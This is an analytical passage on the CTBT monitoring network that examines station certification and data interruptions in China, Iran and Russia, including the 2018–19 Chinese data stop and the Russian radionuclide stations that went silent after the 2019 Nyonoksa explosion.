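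The four blank entries do not have this legal problem, because in 1996 the signatories left it to the Commission to choose their hosts. Frantz and colleagues recommend that it now choose hosts in regions with poor coverage. The entries are still blank after thirty years, which suggests that the law was never the main difficulty. If a neighbour of India hosted one of these stations, the station's most obvious use would be to monitor India, and the host would have to deal with India's reaction.

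The new site would also have to detect what the old one was meant to detect. Seismic waves weaken with distance, so a replacement several hundred kilometres further from a possible test site may miss small events that the original would have caught, and local noise from traffic or the sea can make them even harder to detect. An infrasound station needs room for several sensors set well apart and sheltered from the wind. A radionuclide station relies on the wind to carry radioactive material to it, so one that is usually upwind of a test site is of little use for monitoring that site, however close it is. The best replacements for India's four stations might well be in different countries, each of which would have to agree.

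Moving both of Pakistan's stations abroad could also remove the basis for its seat in Vienna, if its observer status rests on being a designated host. The Commission would gain two stations in second-best locations but might lose its most regular contact with one of the three Annex 2 states that have never signed.

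## China's stations, from construction to certification

China signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature and has since built ten of its eleven stations, but the Secretariat certified none of them until December 2016. In 2018, within months of the fifth certification, all five certified stations stopped sending data to Vienna and did not resume for more than a year. The United States later accused China of blocking the data. The Secretariat attributed the interruption to its unfinished contract negotiations with the stations' operators.

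CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists twelve facilities in China, including a planned laboratory. The certification dates in the table come from the announcements and reports discussed below.

| Facility | Type | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS12 | Primary seismic | Hailar | Certified 27 November 2017 |
| PS13 | Primary seismic | Lanzhou | Certified 27 November 2017 |
| AS20 | Auxiliary seismic | Baijiatuan | Installed |
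| AS21 | Auxiliary seismic | Kunming | Installed |
| AS22 | Auxiliary seismic | Sheshan | Installed, certification process begun October 2025 |
| AS23 | Auxiliary seismic | Xi'an | Installed, certification process begun October 2025 |
| RN20 | Radionuclide | Beijing | Certified 8 December 2017 |
| RN21 | Radionuclide | Lanzhou | Certified December 2016 |
| RN22 | Radionuclide | Guangzhou | Certified 13 September 2017 |
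| IS15 | Infrasound | Beijing | Under construction |
| IS16 | Infrasound | Kunming | Certified in the second half of 2025 |
| RL6 | Laboratory | Beijing | Planned |

China's four auxiliary seismic stations were among the eight worldwide that were complete but uncertified at the end of 2025. Including IS15, China has five of the 27 stations that still lack certification.

### Ten stations and no data

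China built up its network in roughly the decade before 2013, according to the South China Morning Post. At least one station, RN21, was producing useful measurements well before the CTBTO in Vienna had access to them. It detected radioactivity from the Fukushima reactor accident in Japan in 2011, as its operator recalled at the ceremony described in CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016), and the readings helped inform people living nearby.

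This changed in August 2013, when Zerbo visited and agreed with Zhang Yulin, a deputy defence minister, to go ahead with sending data from the Chinese stations to the IDC. Physics Today reported that the promise covered ten sites, three of which measure radionuclides. The Commission presented the transfer as part of testing and evaluation, so the agreement, as announced, did not settle the terms for running the stations after certification.

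The Chinese stations were especially attractive because North Korea had carried out its third nuclear test six months earlier. The IMS had detected radioactive gas linked to that test, but too little xenon had reached any detector to show whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium. Physics Today expected Chinese data to remove this difficulty in future. That was optimistic, since a station can't detect gas that stays underground or blows away from it, but three more air samplers in a neighbouring country would improve the chance of collecting enough xenon.

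In September 2013 some Chinese station operators trained in Vienna for two days. CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers* says much of the course dealt with how to conclude contracts for testing and evaluation (T&E). One participant spoke of trying to "push our stations to the T&E level", so in his view they had not yet reached it, although the Secretariat already described ten of them as operational.

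Data began to arrive on 1 January 2014. According to the Commission's announcement, which UNRCPD reproduced, no Chinese station had been connected to the IDC until 2013, so this was a first connection and not a resumption. It was also partial, as the announcement referred to "key" stations. When the Secretariat certified RN21 almost three years later, only five others were sending data regularly, which made six of the ten stations China had promised.

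Records conflict on when IS16, the infrasound station at Kunming, was installed. The Secretariat's account of the September 2013 training includes a photograph captioned as a celebration of the station's installation, but according to the January 2014 announcement, installation was still expected later that year. In either case, IS16 was certified more than a decade after it was installed.

### Five certificates in twelve months

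RN21 received its certificate at a ceremony in Lanzhou on 16 December 2016, nearly three years after Chinese data first reached Vienna. The wait for IS54 was seven months. The Chinese stations may have needed more technical work because they had run for years without a link to the IDC, but the Secretariat has not published an explanation.

CTBTO certified the next four stations in the last four months of 2017, according to *2017*, its notice from that December: RN22 in Guangzhou in September, the two primary seismic stations in November and RN20 in Beijing in December. Each primary station is an array of nine spaced sensors. By comparing when a wave reaches each sensor, analysts can estimate the direction it came from and pick out signals too weak for a single instrument. The Secretariat valued the two seismic stations because they filled an important gap in its coverage of the region.

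The notice also says that each seismic array sends its measurements to a central recording facility at the station. From there they go to China's national data centre in Beijing, which relays them to Vienna. Chinese officials could therefore stop the data from both arrays in Beijing, without sending anybody to Hailar or Lanzhou. The radionuclide stations at Beijing and Guangzhou are manual, so they depend on staff to handle the air samples.

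Civilian bodies run all five stations. The Secretariat set up the two arrays with the geophysics institute of China's seismological bureau. Disease-control authorities in Beijing and Gansu province operate RN20 and RN21, and a radiation monitoring centre in Guangdong operates RN22. But Zerbo also dealt with the armed forces throughout. In 2016 he met a general from the equipment development department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's military, and in January 2018 he met Zhang again, by then in a senior post in the same department. These meetings suggest that the military had a say in the stations' future, though they don't show how much of a say it had or that it ever objected to a data transfer.

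Foreign Minister Wang Yi committed China to further certifications during the 2018 visit, according to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*. The Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified* quoted him as willing to "promote the construction and certification of follow-up stations". China did not receive its next certificate for more than seven and a half years.

### The data stop of 2018 and 2019

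The Secretariat and the US government agree that all five certified stations stopped transmitting in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. Neither has published the exact date the data stopped. The Secretariat placed the interruption in 2018, and the State Department wrote that the data had been missing for more than a year when they returned, so the interruption began by August 2018 and lasted between about 12 and 20 months.

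The American accusation appeared in the annual report on compliance with arms control agreements, which covered events in 2019. According to a U.S. State Department (2020) notice, the summary is dated 15 April 2020 and the full text 23 June. In the full report, the U.S. State Department (2020) described China as "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations to the IDC. It gave this as one of several reasons for doubting whether China's moratorium on testing met the American "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The other reasons were a high level of activity and extensive digging at Lop Nor, China's test site in the north-west; possible preparations to use the site year-round; and the use of chambers built to contain explosions.

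The report wrongly dates the stations' certification to 2018. The Secretariat had certified all five by December 2017. The error does not undermine the main point, since the data did stop after certification. The word "frequently" is harder to check because the unclassified text gives dates for only one interruption, though it refers to further information in a classified annex.

A spokeswoman for the Secretariat answered the charge in a Wall Street Journal article, carried by Fox Business as *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. She said that the certified stations had stopped sending data in 2018, after testing, evaluation and certification were complete. At the time, the Secretariat and the Chinese operators were still negotiating contracts for "post-certification activity". They finished negotiating in August 2019, and all five stations started sending data again. She said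 there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

China's public reply focused on the suggestion that it was testing. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the allegations "totally unfounded" on 16 April 2020, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China refutes U.S.'s 'groundless' report, says committed to moratorium on nuclear tests* (2020) also reported his complaint that Washington had made itself the judge of other countries. Zhao also said that China had made an important contribution to the Preparatory Commission's work. Fu Cong, head of the ministry's arms control department, later posted a list of what he considered the American report's omissions, most of them treaties that the United States had left or obstructed. The list, which VOA reprinted, does not mention station data. In these responses China neither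 accepted nor contradicted the Secretariat's explanation.

### Negotiating and blocking

The two accounts could both be true, because a government that withholds data until it gets the contract terms it wants is both negotiating and blocking the data. The spokeswoman explained what the two sides were discussing in 2018 and 2019, but she did not say who had decided that the stations would send no data in the meantime, or why they could not keep transmitting under their earlier arrangements.

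Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, went further in China's defence, writing in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (2020) that the interruptions "were part of the normal process of certifying the stations". This seems too generous. The stations had already been certified when the data stopped, and an interruption of more than a year at every certified station in a country is long for an administrative process.

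The interruption also suggests a decision made above the level of the individual stations. Four separate organisations ran the five stations, yet all five stopped transmitting and all resumed once the contracts were agreed. RN21 had passed certification a year before the others, so if stations stopped automatically when their testing phase ended, it should have stopped at the start of 2017. The Secretariat dated the interruption to 2018 for all five. Most likely, officials in Beijing treated the stations as a group. They may have done so to put pressure on the Secretariat, or simply because one set of negotiations covered every operator and nobody had authority to transmit until it ended.

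The stop is very weak evidence of a secret nuclear test. The State Department conceded that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data, and claimed only that it could not rule out activity inconsistent with the moratorium. CSIS, a Washington research institute, noted that most of the report's findings on Chinese testing described concerns on which the department could not reach a determination. The stop also does not point to any particular event. It affected Guangzhou, near the south coast, as well as Lanzhou, and it lasted at least a year, much longer than needed to hide a single small explosion from China's own sensors. The activity at Lop Nor that worried the department continued throughout 2019, including the last months of the year, when the stations were transmitting again.

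None of this rules out a test. A long interruption would have helped conceal one on any day within it, even if it was a clumsy way to do so. Better evidence may exist in China. If the instruments went on recording while the link was down, China could give the IDC the stored data, and analysts could search them for unexplained events and check their authentication for signs of tampering. Neither the Secretariat's spokeswoman nor the State Department said whether China had supplied any of the missing data. The correspondence over the contracts would show which side held out and over what, but not what happened at Lop Nor.

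The State Department dropped the charge from its next report, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, but kept its concerns about year-round use of the site and a lack of transparency. By then the stations were sending data again and a new administration had taken office, so the omission is not a retraction. Washington has since accused China of a specific test in June 2020, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry denies, but the stations had resumed transmission ten months earlier.

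### The sixth certificate and the October 2025 ceremony

IS16 became China's sixth certified station in 2025. The Secretariat must have certified it between July and 24 October, when Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, handed over the certificate in Beijing. CTBTO (2025) reported 292 certified stations worldwide on 30 June, and the annual report gave 293 at the end of December, with IS16 as the only addition.

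On the same day Floyd attended an event for two auxiliary seismic stations, AS22 at Sheshan and AS23 at Xi'an. Neither station had been certified, although the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025) calls the event the "Launching Ceremony of Certification", which could easily be read to mean that both had. Floyd's own post, as reported in Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025), described the launch of a certification process. The number of certified auxiliary stations was 110 at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and the Secretariat's country profile lists AS22 and AS23 as "Installed".

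IS15, the infrasound station in Beijing, has made less progress. The January 2014 announcement named it as the one Chinese station that would remain incomplete once Kunming was finished. It is now under construction, and was one of only two stations in the network at that stage at the end of 2025. The other was evidently IS54.

### Why it has taken so long

In 2013, outsiders' favourite explanation was that radionuclide data are sensitive. The South China Morning Post reported that China had been "especially leery" of providing them while it built its network, and quoted a former analyst at the Secretariat who thought that the Chinese had "come around". The reluctance would make sense, because an air sampler detects releases from reactors and other nuclear plants as well as from weapon tests. RN21 detected releases from Fukushima, in another country, and a station in Lanzhou might just as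 easily reveal something about Chinese facilities unrelated to testing.

This may explain why China sent no data before 2013, but it cannot explain what happened afterwards. The first Chinese station to be certified was a radionuclide station, and all three of China's radionuclide stations were certified by the end of 2017. The stations that are still uncertified measure ground motion or sound.

China's country profile describes its facility agreement as still "to be concluded". China has received six certifications without one, but the lack of an agreement matters more for the flow of data after certification. The deal that restored the data in August 2019 consisted of contracts with station operators. A contract with a provincial monitoring centre can keep a station staffed and supplied, but it is a poor substitute for a promise by the Chinese government to let the data leave the country.

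The Secretariat has put forward only one cause, the operating contracts, and only for the interruption of 2018 and 2019. It has not disclosed which terms were in dispute. They could have concerned money, access for foreign technicians, liability for faults or the handling of data. A contract dispute also would not explain why the four auxiliary stations are uncertified, since they do not qualify for this kind of support. Certifying them would oblige China to meet the Secretariat's standards for little money in return. But the sums are small for a country as wealthy as China, and low priority seems a more likely explanation than cost.

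Relations with Washington may also have influenced the pace. Xu Guangyu, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, told the South China Morning Post in 2013 that China and Russia would not ratify the treaty while the United States rejected it. He was wrong about Russia, which had ratified it in 2000. But he also argued that a more active role in the organisation would let China put pressure on the Americans. If so, certifying stations is an easy way to show support for a treaty that China has no immediate plan to ratify, and the timing can follow diplomacy. The ceremonies during Zerbo's visit in 2018 and Floyd's in 2025 fit this interpretation, because both gave Chinese officials an occasion to restate their support for the test ban. But the same dates would also fit a slow technical programme whose results officials held back for important visitors.

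### What certification changed in Vienna

The IDC began receiving data from Chinese stations in 2014, before they were certified. It later received nothing for a year or more from five stations that had been certified. The contracts of August 2019 did more than the certificates of 2017 to give analysts in Vienna data from East Asia.

The certificates gave the data more authority, because the Secretariat had now vouched for the instruments. China had accepted a certificate for the sensor at Lanzhou at a public ceremony, so it would find it harder to dismiss a reading from there by blaming a faulty sensor.

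Certification also made missing data easier to see. Before November 2017, the Hailar and Lanzhou arrays could not affect the Secretariat's published availability averages. If both stopped sending data for a year now, the average for the 45 certified primary stations could fall by more than four percentage points. The State Department's complaint also reflected a change in expectations, stressing that China had withheld data "even after" certification.

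The Secretariat now also helps maintain stations in China. CTBTO's annual report lists RN21 and RN22 among the stations that received maintenance or repair visits in 2025, alongside stations in Argentina, Kuwait and Mexico. The work in China takes place without a facility agreement, under arrangements that China and the Secretariat did not settle until August 2019.

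## Iran's stations and the dispute over their data

Iran has one certified station, PS21, which began working near Tehran in December 2001. In 2007 the Secretariat said the station's data had stopped arriving, which Iran denied. In 2018 an Iranian government spokesman said the country was sending no data to Vienna. The public record does not show that Iran's data ever resumed, whereas China's interruption ended on a known date with signed contracts.

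The treaty allots Iran five stations. The 2019 column below comes from a CTBTO status map (2019). The last column draws on the annual report for 2025 and the fellowship paper's list of unbuilt stations.

| Station | Type | Status in March 2019 | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS21 | Primary seismic | Certified | Almost certainly still certified |
| AS46 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed | Probably still uncertified |
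| AS47 | Auxiliary seismic | Installed | Probably still uncertified |
| IS29 | Infrasound | Planned | Not started |
| RN36 | Radionuclide | Planned | Unbuilt |

PS21 is near the village of Charan, 45 km northwest of Tehran. Iran's International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology built it under contract to the Secretariat. It is a three-component station, which records ground motion in three directions at a single point, so it can't determine a signal's direction as precisely as the nine-sensor arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou. CTBTO's announcement of PS21's certification is now dated 15 April 2008, which would place it after the disputed break. But the latest work the announcement describes was done in November 2001, so the Secretariat probably certified the station around the end of that year.

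Iran's two auxiliary stations are at Kerman and Shushtar. A 2018 press report described both as certified, but the Secretariat's map a year later showed them as installed but not certified. Seven auxiliary stations had that status at the end of 2025. Four were Chinese, and Iran's two were probably among the other three.

### The break in 2007

The Secretariat's spokeswoman said that PS21 had stopped transmitting at the end of January. Pirouz Hosseini, Iran's envoy to the UN in Vienna, replied that "the information is erroneous" and that Iran had always supplied data. The Irish Times' agency report, *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing*, gives both statements, but its headline overstates the dispute. The Secretariat was complaining about missing data and had not accused Iran of a test. Iran had not clearly broken a legal duty either, because it had no facility agreement.

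The Secretariat is the better source on whether the data were arriving, because it runs the centre that receives them. Hosseini could still have been partly right if the station was transmitting but the link to the centre had failed. He would probably have mentioned such a fault, though, and The Irish Times reports no explanation from either side.

PS21 stopped sending data after the first UN sanctions on Iran and before the next round, so the break may be connected with sanctions. The UN Security Council had begun passing resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* (2025). By 17 January 2007, about two weeks before the break, the International Atomic Energy Agency had suspended some of its technical aid projects in Iran to comply with new UN sanctions, as Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran*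 (2007) reported. On 15 March, diplomats said that the five permanent members and Germany had agreed on a draft resolution with further sanctions, according to the timeline *Factbox*.

None of these sources says that the sanctions caused the interruption. Iran might have cut off the data in protest, but a protest achieves little if the government insists that nothing has changed, as Iran's envoy did. Sanctions could also have interrupted the data without any decision by the government, by making equipment or payments harder to arrange.

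The summary of CTBTO's *Annual Report 2007* (2008) records that the Secretariat also moved 57 terminals in its communications network to a new technology platform during 2007. A station in a sanctioned country might have lost its link in the move, but the summary does not list the terminals, and January would have been very early in the work.

### The charge of spying from Turkmenistan

In late 2009 the Secretariat announced that it was testing a new primary seismic station, PS44, in Turkmenistan, a few kilometres from the Iranian border. Abolfazl Zohrehvand, a senior Iranian diplomat involved in the nuclear talks, called the CTBT "an espionage treaty which contradicts countries' national sovereignty". He predicted that there would be more stations around Iran to monitor its activities. According to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL, he also suggested that plans to build stations inside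 Iran had been halted.

Annika Thunborg, a spokeswoman for the Secretariat, answered that negotiators had chosen the sites in the mid-1990s, with Iran taking part. PS44 was therefore on the treaty list years before the nuclear dispute began. The station was not secret either. According to CTBTO's *Build-up of IMS stations in Central Asia continues with completion of installation* (2010), Turkmenistan's seismological institute began installing it in early 2008, and its data had been reaching Vienna since 5 October that year. The Secretariat certified it on 19 February 2010.

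Zohrehvand was right that PS44 can monitor Iran. Its ten sensors, spread over about five kilometres, should detect a large explosion just across the border. But every signatory, including Iran, can receive the station's data, which makes it poorly suited to spying. Thunborg added that distance matters less than terrain that carries seismic waves well, and she was right that a distant station on good rock can outperform a noisy one nearby.

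Zohrehvand's remark about halted plans may matter more than the spying charge because it offers a political reason why IS29 and RN36 were never built. But he was one official speaking to the state news agency, and the Secretariat's spokeswoman did not confirm his claim, saying only that several sensors were already in Iran.

### The satellite equipment in 2018

The dispute returned in February 2018, when Al-Monitor (2018) reported that the US deputy secretary of state, John Sullivan, had signed a waiver allowing a Maryland company to supply broadband networks, satellite dishes and wireless equipment to Iran's stations. American law restricts exports to Iran of "dual-use" goods that could help develop nuclear weapons. The Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune identified the company as Hughes Network Systems and reported that the Secretariat had asked for the equipment.

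Bahram Qasemi, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, called the report "incorrect" and "skewed". He said the CTBTO had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in Iran and was receiving no information from the country, because Iran had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

That reason explains little, because China and the United States host working stations without having ratified the treaty. Iran had also let the Secretariat pay for PS21 when it had only signed the treaty. Qasemi's denial that there was any equipment in Iran is also hard to accept, since the Secretariat still listed one certified and two installed stations there a year later. He may have meant that none of it was in use. His statement that no data were leaving the country is more credible, because the foreign ministry was in a position to know.

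Al-Monitor had presented the exports as a boost to oversight of the 2015 nuclear deal. This was misleading, because the deal limited Iran's nuclear activities, while the IMS is designed to detect nuclear explosions. Al-Monitor also wrote that the stations' data would let American policymakers watch Iran's nuclear activity live, which gave Tehran a reason to distance itself from the stations. An Iranian official who confirmed the equipment order would have seemed to confirm that claim too.

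The waiver is the best evidence that sanctions could affect Iran's data in practice, since a satellite link for a test-ban station needed special permission from Washington. But the obstacle it removed was in American law and became known eleven years after PS21 stopped sending data, so the waiver cannot show what happened in 2007.

### Whether the data ever resumed

The statements made between 2007 and 2018 do not settle this. The summary of the CTBTO report for 2007 records 214 certified stations and 219 in the IDC's operations, and does not mention an interruption in Iran. In 2009 the Secretariat referred to three seismic stations in the country, without saying whether they were transmitting. In 2014 Zerbo urged other hosts with "unresolved issues" to follow China's example. He may have had Iran in mind, but he did not name them.

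PS21 may have sent no data for the whole eleven years, or it may have resumed at some point and stopped again. Iran's public position did change. In 2007 its envoy said the country had always supplied data, but in 2018 its foreign ministry treated sending none as the natural consequence of not having ratified the treaty. The later position is worse for the station's future because it makes withholding data a matter of principle, when the cause might have been a fault or a temporary decision.

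Availability records for PS21 itself would settle the question. The published average for the primary network is low enough to be consistent with PS21 sending no data in 2024, but it doesn't show whether that happened. Such an outage alone would have lowered the average for the 45 certified primary stations by 2.2 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the total shortfall.

Iran has the expertise to run seismic stations, so a lack of it does not explain the gap. The University of Tehran opened its first seismic station in 1958, and three Iranian stations later belonged to the World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network (Dezvareh Rasanani and Hashemi Gazar, *Seismic Observation Network and Seismicity of Iran*, 2016). The institute that built PS21 runs a separate national network, which had 28 active stations according to *Improvements on the Broadband Seismic Network of Iran* (2019).

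### The Semnan earthquake of 5 October 2024

Two seismic events in Iran on 5 October 2024 led to speculation that the country had tested a nuclear weapon. CTBTO (2024) reported that more than 25 IMS stations had supplied data on them. The events, at 03:29 and 19:15 UTC, had body-wave magnitudes (mb) of 4.0 and 4.2 on a logarithmic scale that measures an event's size from waves travelling through the Earth's interior.

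The announcement places both events in the northern province of Semnan, but the coordinates it gives are about 500 km apart. Only the second event, roughly 110 km east-southeast of Tehran, fits that description. The first was much further south, towards the east of the country.

The Secretariat judged both events consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area, and cited two of similar size, from August 2015 and January 2018. Waves from events in nearly the same place reach a given station through nearly the same rock, so if the recordings look alike, the sources were probably alike too. An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side.

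Signatories had this result within two days. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, published it on Telegram before TASS's *Nuclear test ban organization says Iranian seismic event looks like earthquake* appeared on 7 October. Floyd repeated the finding in April 2026 in response to continuing claims on social media.

The case shows that the network can examine a magnitude-4 event in Iran with or without PS21. The Secretariat did not name the stations it used, so they may have included Iranian ones, but the analysis did not depend on any single station.

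A working PS21 would still have helped. Based on the published coordinates, it is about 150 km from the second event, while PS44 in Turkmenistan is about 600 km away. At typical speeds for the upper crust, the first compressional waves would reach PS21 after about 25 seconds and the shear waves about 18 seconds later, and analysts could use that interval as an independent check on the distance. The high-frequency part of the signal fades quickly as it travels, so it would be stronger at PS21, making the two kinds of wave easier to compare. If PS21 had been transmitting since 2015, analysts could also have compared all three Semnan events on the same nearby instrument.

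PS21 would have been less useful for measuring the event's depth. Knowing the depth could have settled the argument, because most earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can place a bomb. In a simple straight-line calculation, waves from a source 10 km down would travel only about 300 metres further to PS21 than waves from the surface, and would arrive about a twentieth of a second later. A station within 10 or 20 km would easily distinguish the two depths. Iran's national networks may have had a station that close, but their records do not carry the IMS's authentication.

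The Semnan earthquake tested the network under fairly easy conditions. PS21 would matter more for an explosion too small for distant stations to record well. According to Abdulla's *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can’t catch every nuclear test*, Floyd told reporters that the network would detect any nuclear explosion of at least 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, but that the Secretariat was "way less confident" below that.

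### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. During the first war, on 20 June 2025, a magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck near Semnan, about 45 km from the second event of October 2024. Earthquake Track's *Recent Earthquakes Near Tehran, Iran* lists its depth as exactly 10 km, as it does for other earthquakes across northern and central Iran. Seismologists often assume that depth when their data cannot determine it, so the figure is poor evidence about any one event.

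The wars have brought no announced change in the status of Iran's stations. CTBTO's annual report for 2025 lists no certifications, revalidations, or maintenance or recovery visits in Iran. That is weak evidence about PS21, because the Secretariat also supports many stations remotely.

Iran still takes part in the treaty organization's meetings in Vienna and publicly supports the treaty. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the second war began, its delegation reaffirmed an "unwavering commitment" to the treaty's objectives. In *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna also urged the Secretariat not to start new projects to measure background levels of radioactive noble gases until the signatories had agreed on guidance. The delegation did not mention Iran's own stations or whether the fighting had damaged them.

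In June, Iran objected more explicitly to the Secretariat's wider role. It argued in *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026) that the Secretariat must not act in a way that "anticipates the implementation of the Treaty", because a system that already works in practice could reduce nuclear-weapon states' incentive to ratify. In August, Iran applied the same principle to the Secretariat's spending and development in *Iran Statement at 67th Working Group B of the CTBTO* (2026). It also asked for reliable funding for training and announced that it would attend part of an inspection exercise in Namibia.

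The delegation did not use this argument to justify withholding data, but the argument resembles Qasemi's reasoning in 2018. If the Secretariat should do less until the treaty is in force, a host country can more easily defend leaving its stations idle. But Article IV requires the network to be ready when the treaty takes effect, which is possible only if the Secretariat builds and tests stations beforehand.

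## Russia's silent stations in 2019 and its withdrawn ratification in 2023

Several of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data in August 2019, although Russia had ratified the treaty 19 years earlier and had a facility agreement in force. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, but the public evidence suggests that its stations have kept running. This record does not fit the explanation Iran's foreign ministry gave in 2018, that Iran sent no data because it had not ratified the treaty.

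### The stations that stopped

On the morning of 8 August 2019, an explosion killed at least five people at a weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. It was an accident, not a nuclear test. One seismic and three infrasound IMS stations recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said only that the accident involved "isotopic power sources" (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

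Russia then had seven working radionuclide stations, with an eighth under construction at Norilsk. By 13 August only two of the seven were sending data to Vienna. The table compares the date each station stopped sending data with the date the radioactive cloud should have arrived. Most of the arrival dates are the University of Vienna's readings of a simulation that Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, posted on Twitter on 18 August.

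| Station | Modelled arrival of the cloud | Data stopped | Last reported status, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna (RN61) | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov (RN54) | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | 10 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo (RN59) | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino (RN57) | Possibly 15–18 August; outside the simulation's map | 13 August | Sending again by 20 August |
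| Peleduy (RN56) | Not given | By 13 August | Sending again by 20 August |
| Ussuriysk (RN58) | Not on the cloud's path | Did not stop | Sending |
| Kamchatka (RN60) | Not on the cloud's path | Did not stop | Sending |

Early reports counted four silent stations because the Secretariat had not mentioned Peleduy. It became the fifth when Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again. He added that both were "backfilling", or sending the data they had stored during the interruption, and praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation", according to TASS. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) lists Zalesovo instead of Bilibino as back online, but Zerbo's own message is the better source. It is unclear when Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo resumed. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica,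 2019) suggests that all three were still silent on 23 August.

Russia gave two explanations. Its officials first told the Secretariat that Dubna and Kirov were having "communication and network issues", a spokeswoman in Vienna told The Independent. Then on 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said sending data was "strictly voluntary" for any country and the organisation's mandate did not extend to weapons development. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019) summarised this as Russia telling Vienna that the accident was none of its business.

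Ryabkov had a point about the mandate, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions and a failed missile engine is not one. But an air sampler cannot collect only the particles that concern the treaty, so a host that may switch it off whenever something else is in the air can withhold any of its data. He also left out Russia's facility agreement, which probably obliged Russia to transmit. And if a network fault caused the silence, Russia did not need to argue that it was free to send nothing.

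### Fault or decision

The timing is the strongest evidence that Russia withheld the data. Dubna stopped transmitting on the day the cloud was due there, and Kirov stopped a day before the cloud was due. Zalesovo, in southern Siberia, transmitted for three more days and stopped on the day the cloud was due there. The stations normally send data once a day, so Dubna and Kirov stopped before they could have sent any data on air from the accident.

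The two stations that never stopped were the two that Meduza identified as away from the cloud's path. If five of the seven stations had failed at random, the chance of exactly those two surviving would have been 1 in 21, even before considering when the others failed. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely.

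That calculation rules out a coincidence, but not a shared fault. The Defence Ministry ran all seven stations, so a failure in its communications could have cut off several at once. The fault would have had to disconnect two stations in European Russia on 10 August and spread to Siberia and the far north-east by 13 August, while missing Kamchatka and Ussuriysk. This is possible, but Russia published nothing to support it.

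The ministry also had a motive, since it had carried out the missile test. The mix of isotopes in the air could have shown whether the device contained a reactor or a "nuclear battery", which runs on heat from radioactive decay, and perhaps revealed something about its design. Every signatory, including the United States, would have received the measurements.

A report from another Russian agency makes a complete cover-up less likely. In late August, the state weather service, Roshydromet, said it had detected strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. These are products of nuclear fission, so they point to a reactor. If the government's main aim had been to hide a reactor's involvement, it probably would not have let the weather service publish this. But Pollack noted that the four isotopes revealed little except that fission had occurred.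 The ministry could still have wanted to protect the details of the engine, or it may not have consulted the weather service.

The evidence is weaker for Peleduy and Bilibino. Both are further east than Zalesovo, and both were silent by 13 August, probably before the cloud could have reached them. They returned within about a week and began to supply the missing data. This would be normal after a repaired connection, but it is also consistent with officials checking the stored measurements and releasing them once they had found nothing sensitive. In either case, the two stations must have kept recording while they were silent. Anne Pellegrino, another Middlebury analyst, had told Bushuev and Lasica that all the silent stations were probably still recording.

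Deliberate withholding is therefore much more likely than a technical explanation for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, and somewhat more likely for the other two stations. Communication logs could settle the matter, as could the stored measurements from Dubna and Kirov for the days after 10 August. If Russia supplied a complete and properly authenticated set of those measurements soon afterwards, the technical explanation would be considerably more plausible.

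Zerbo hinted at a link without making an accusation. He referred to "technical problems" at the stations, published a map that let anyone compare the cloud's path with the outages, and thanked the operators as soon as two stations came back online. This caution was sensible because his organisation could not compel Russia to reconnect the other stations, but it left outside analysts to make the accusation.

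Jeffrey Lewis, also of the Middlebury Institute, argued in Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to conceal an event by withholding data. He was right about the explosion itself, which four seismic and infrasound stations had recorded. But in the simulation, the cloud stayed almost entirely over Russia for ten days and first reached a foreign station, Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, on 18 August. By then it had thinned and its shorter-lived isotopes had decayed, so Russia could still withhold the best evidence of what had exploded.

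### What the 2023 law changed

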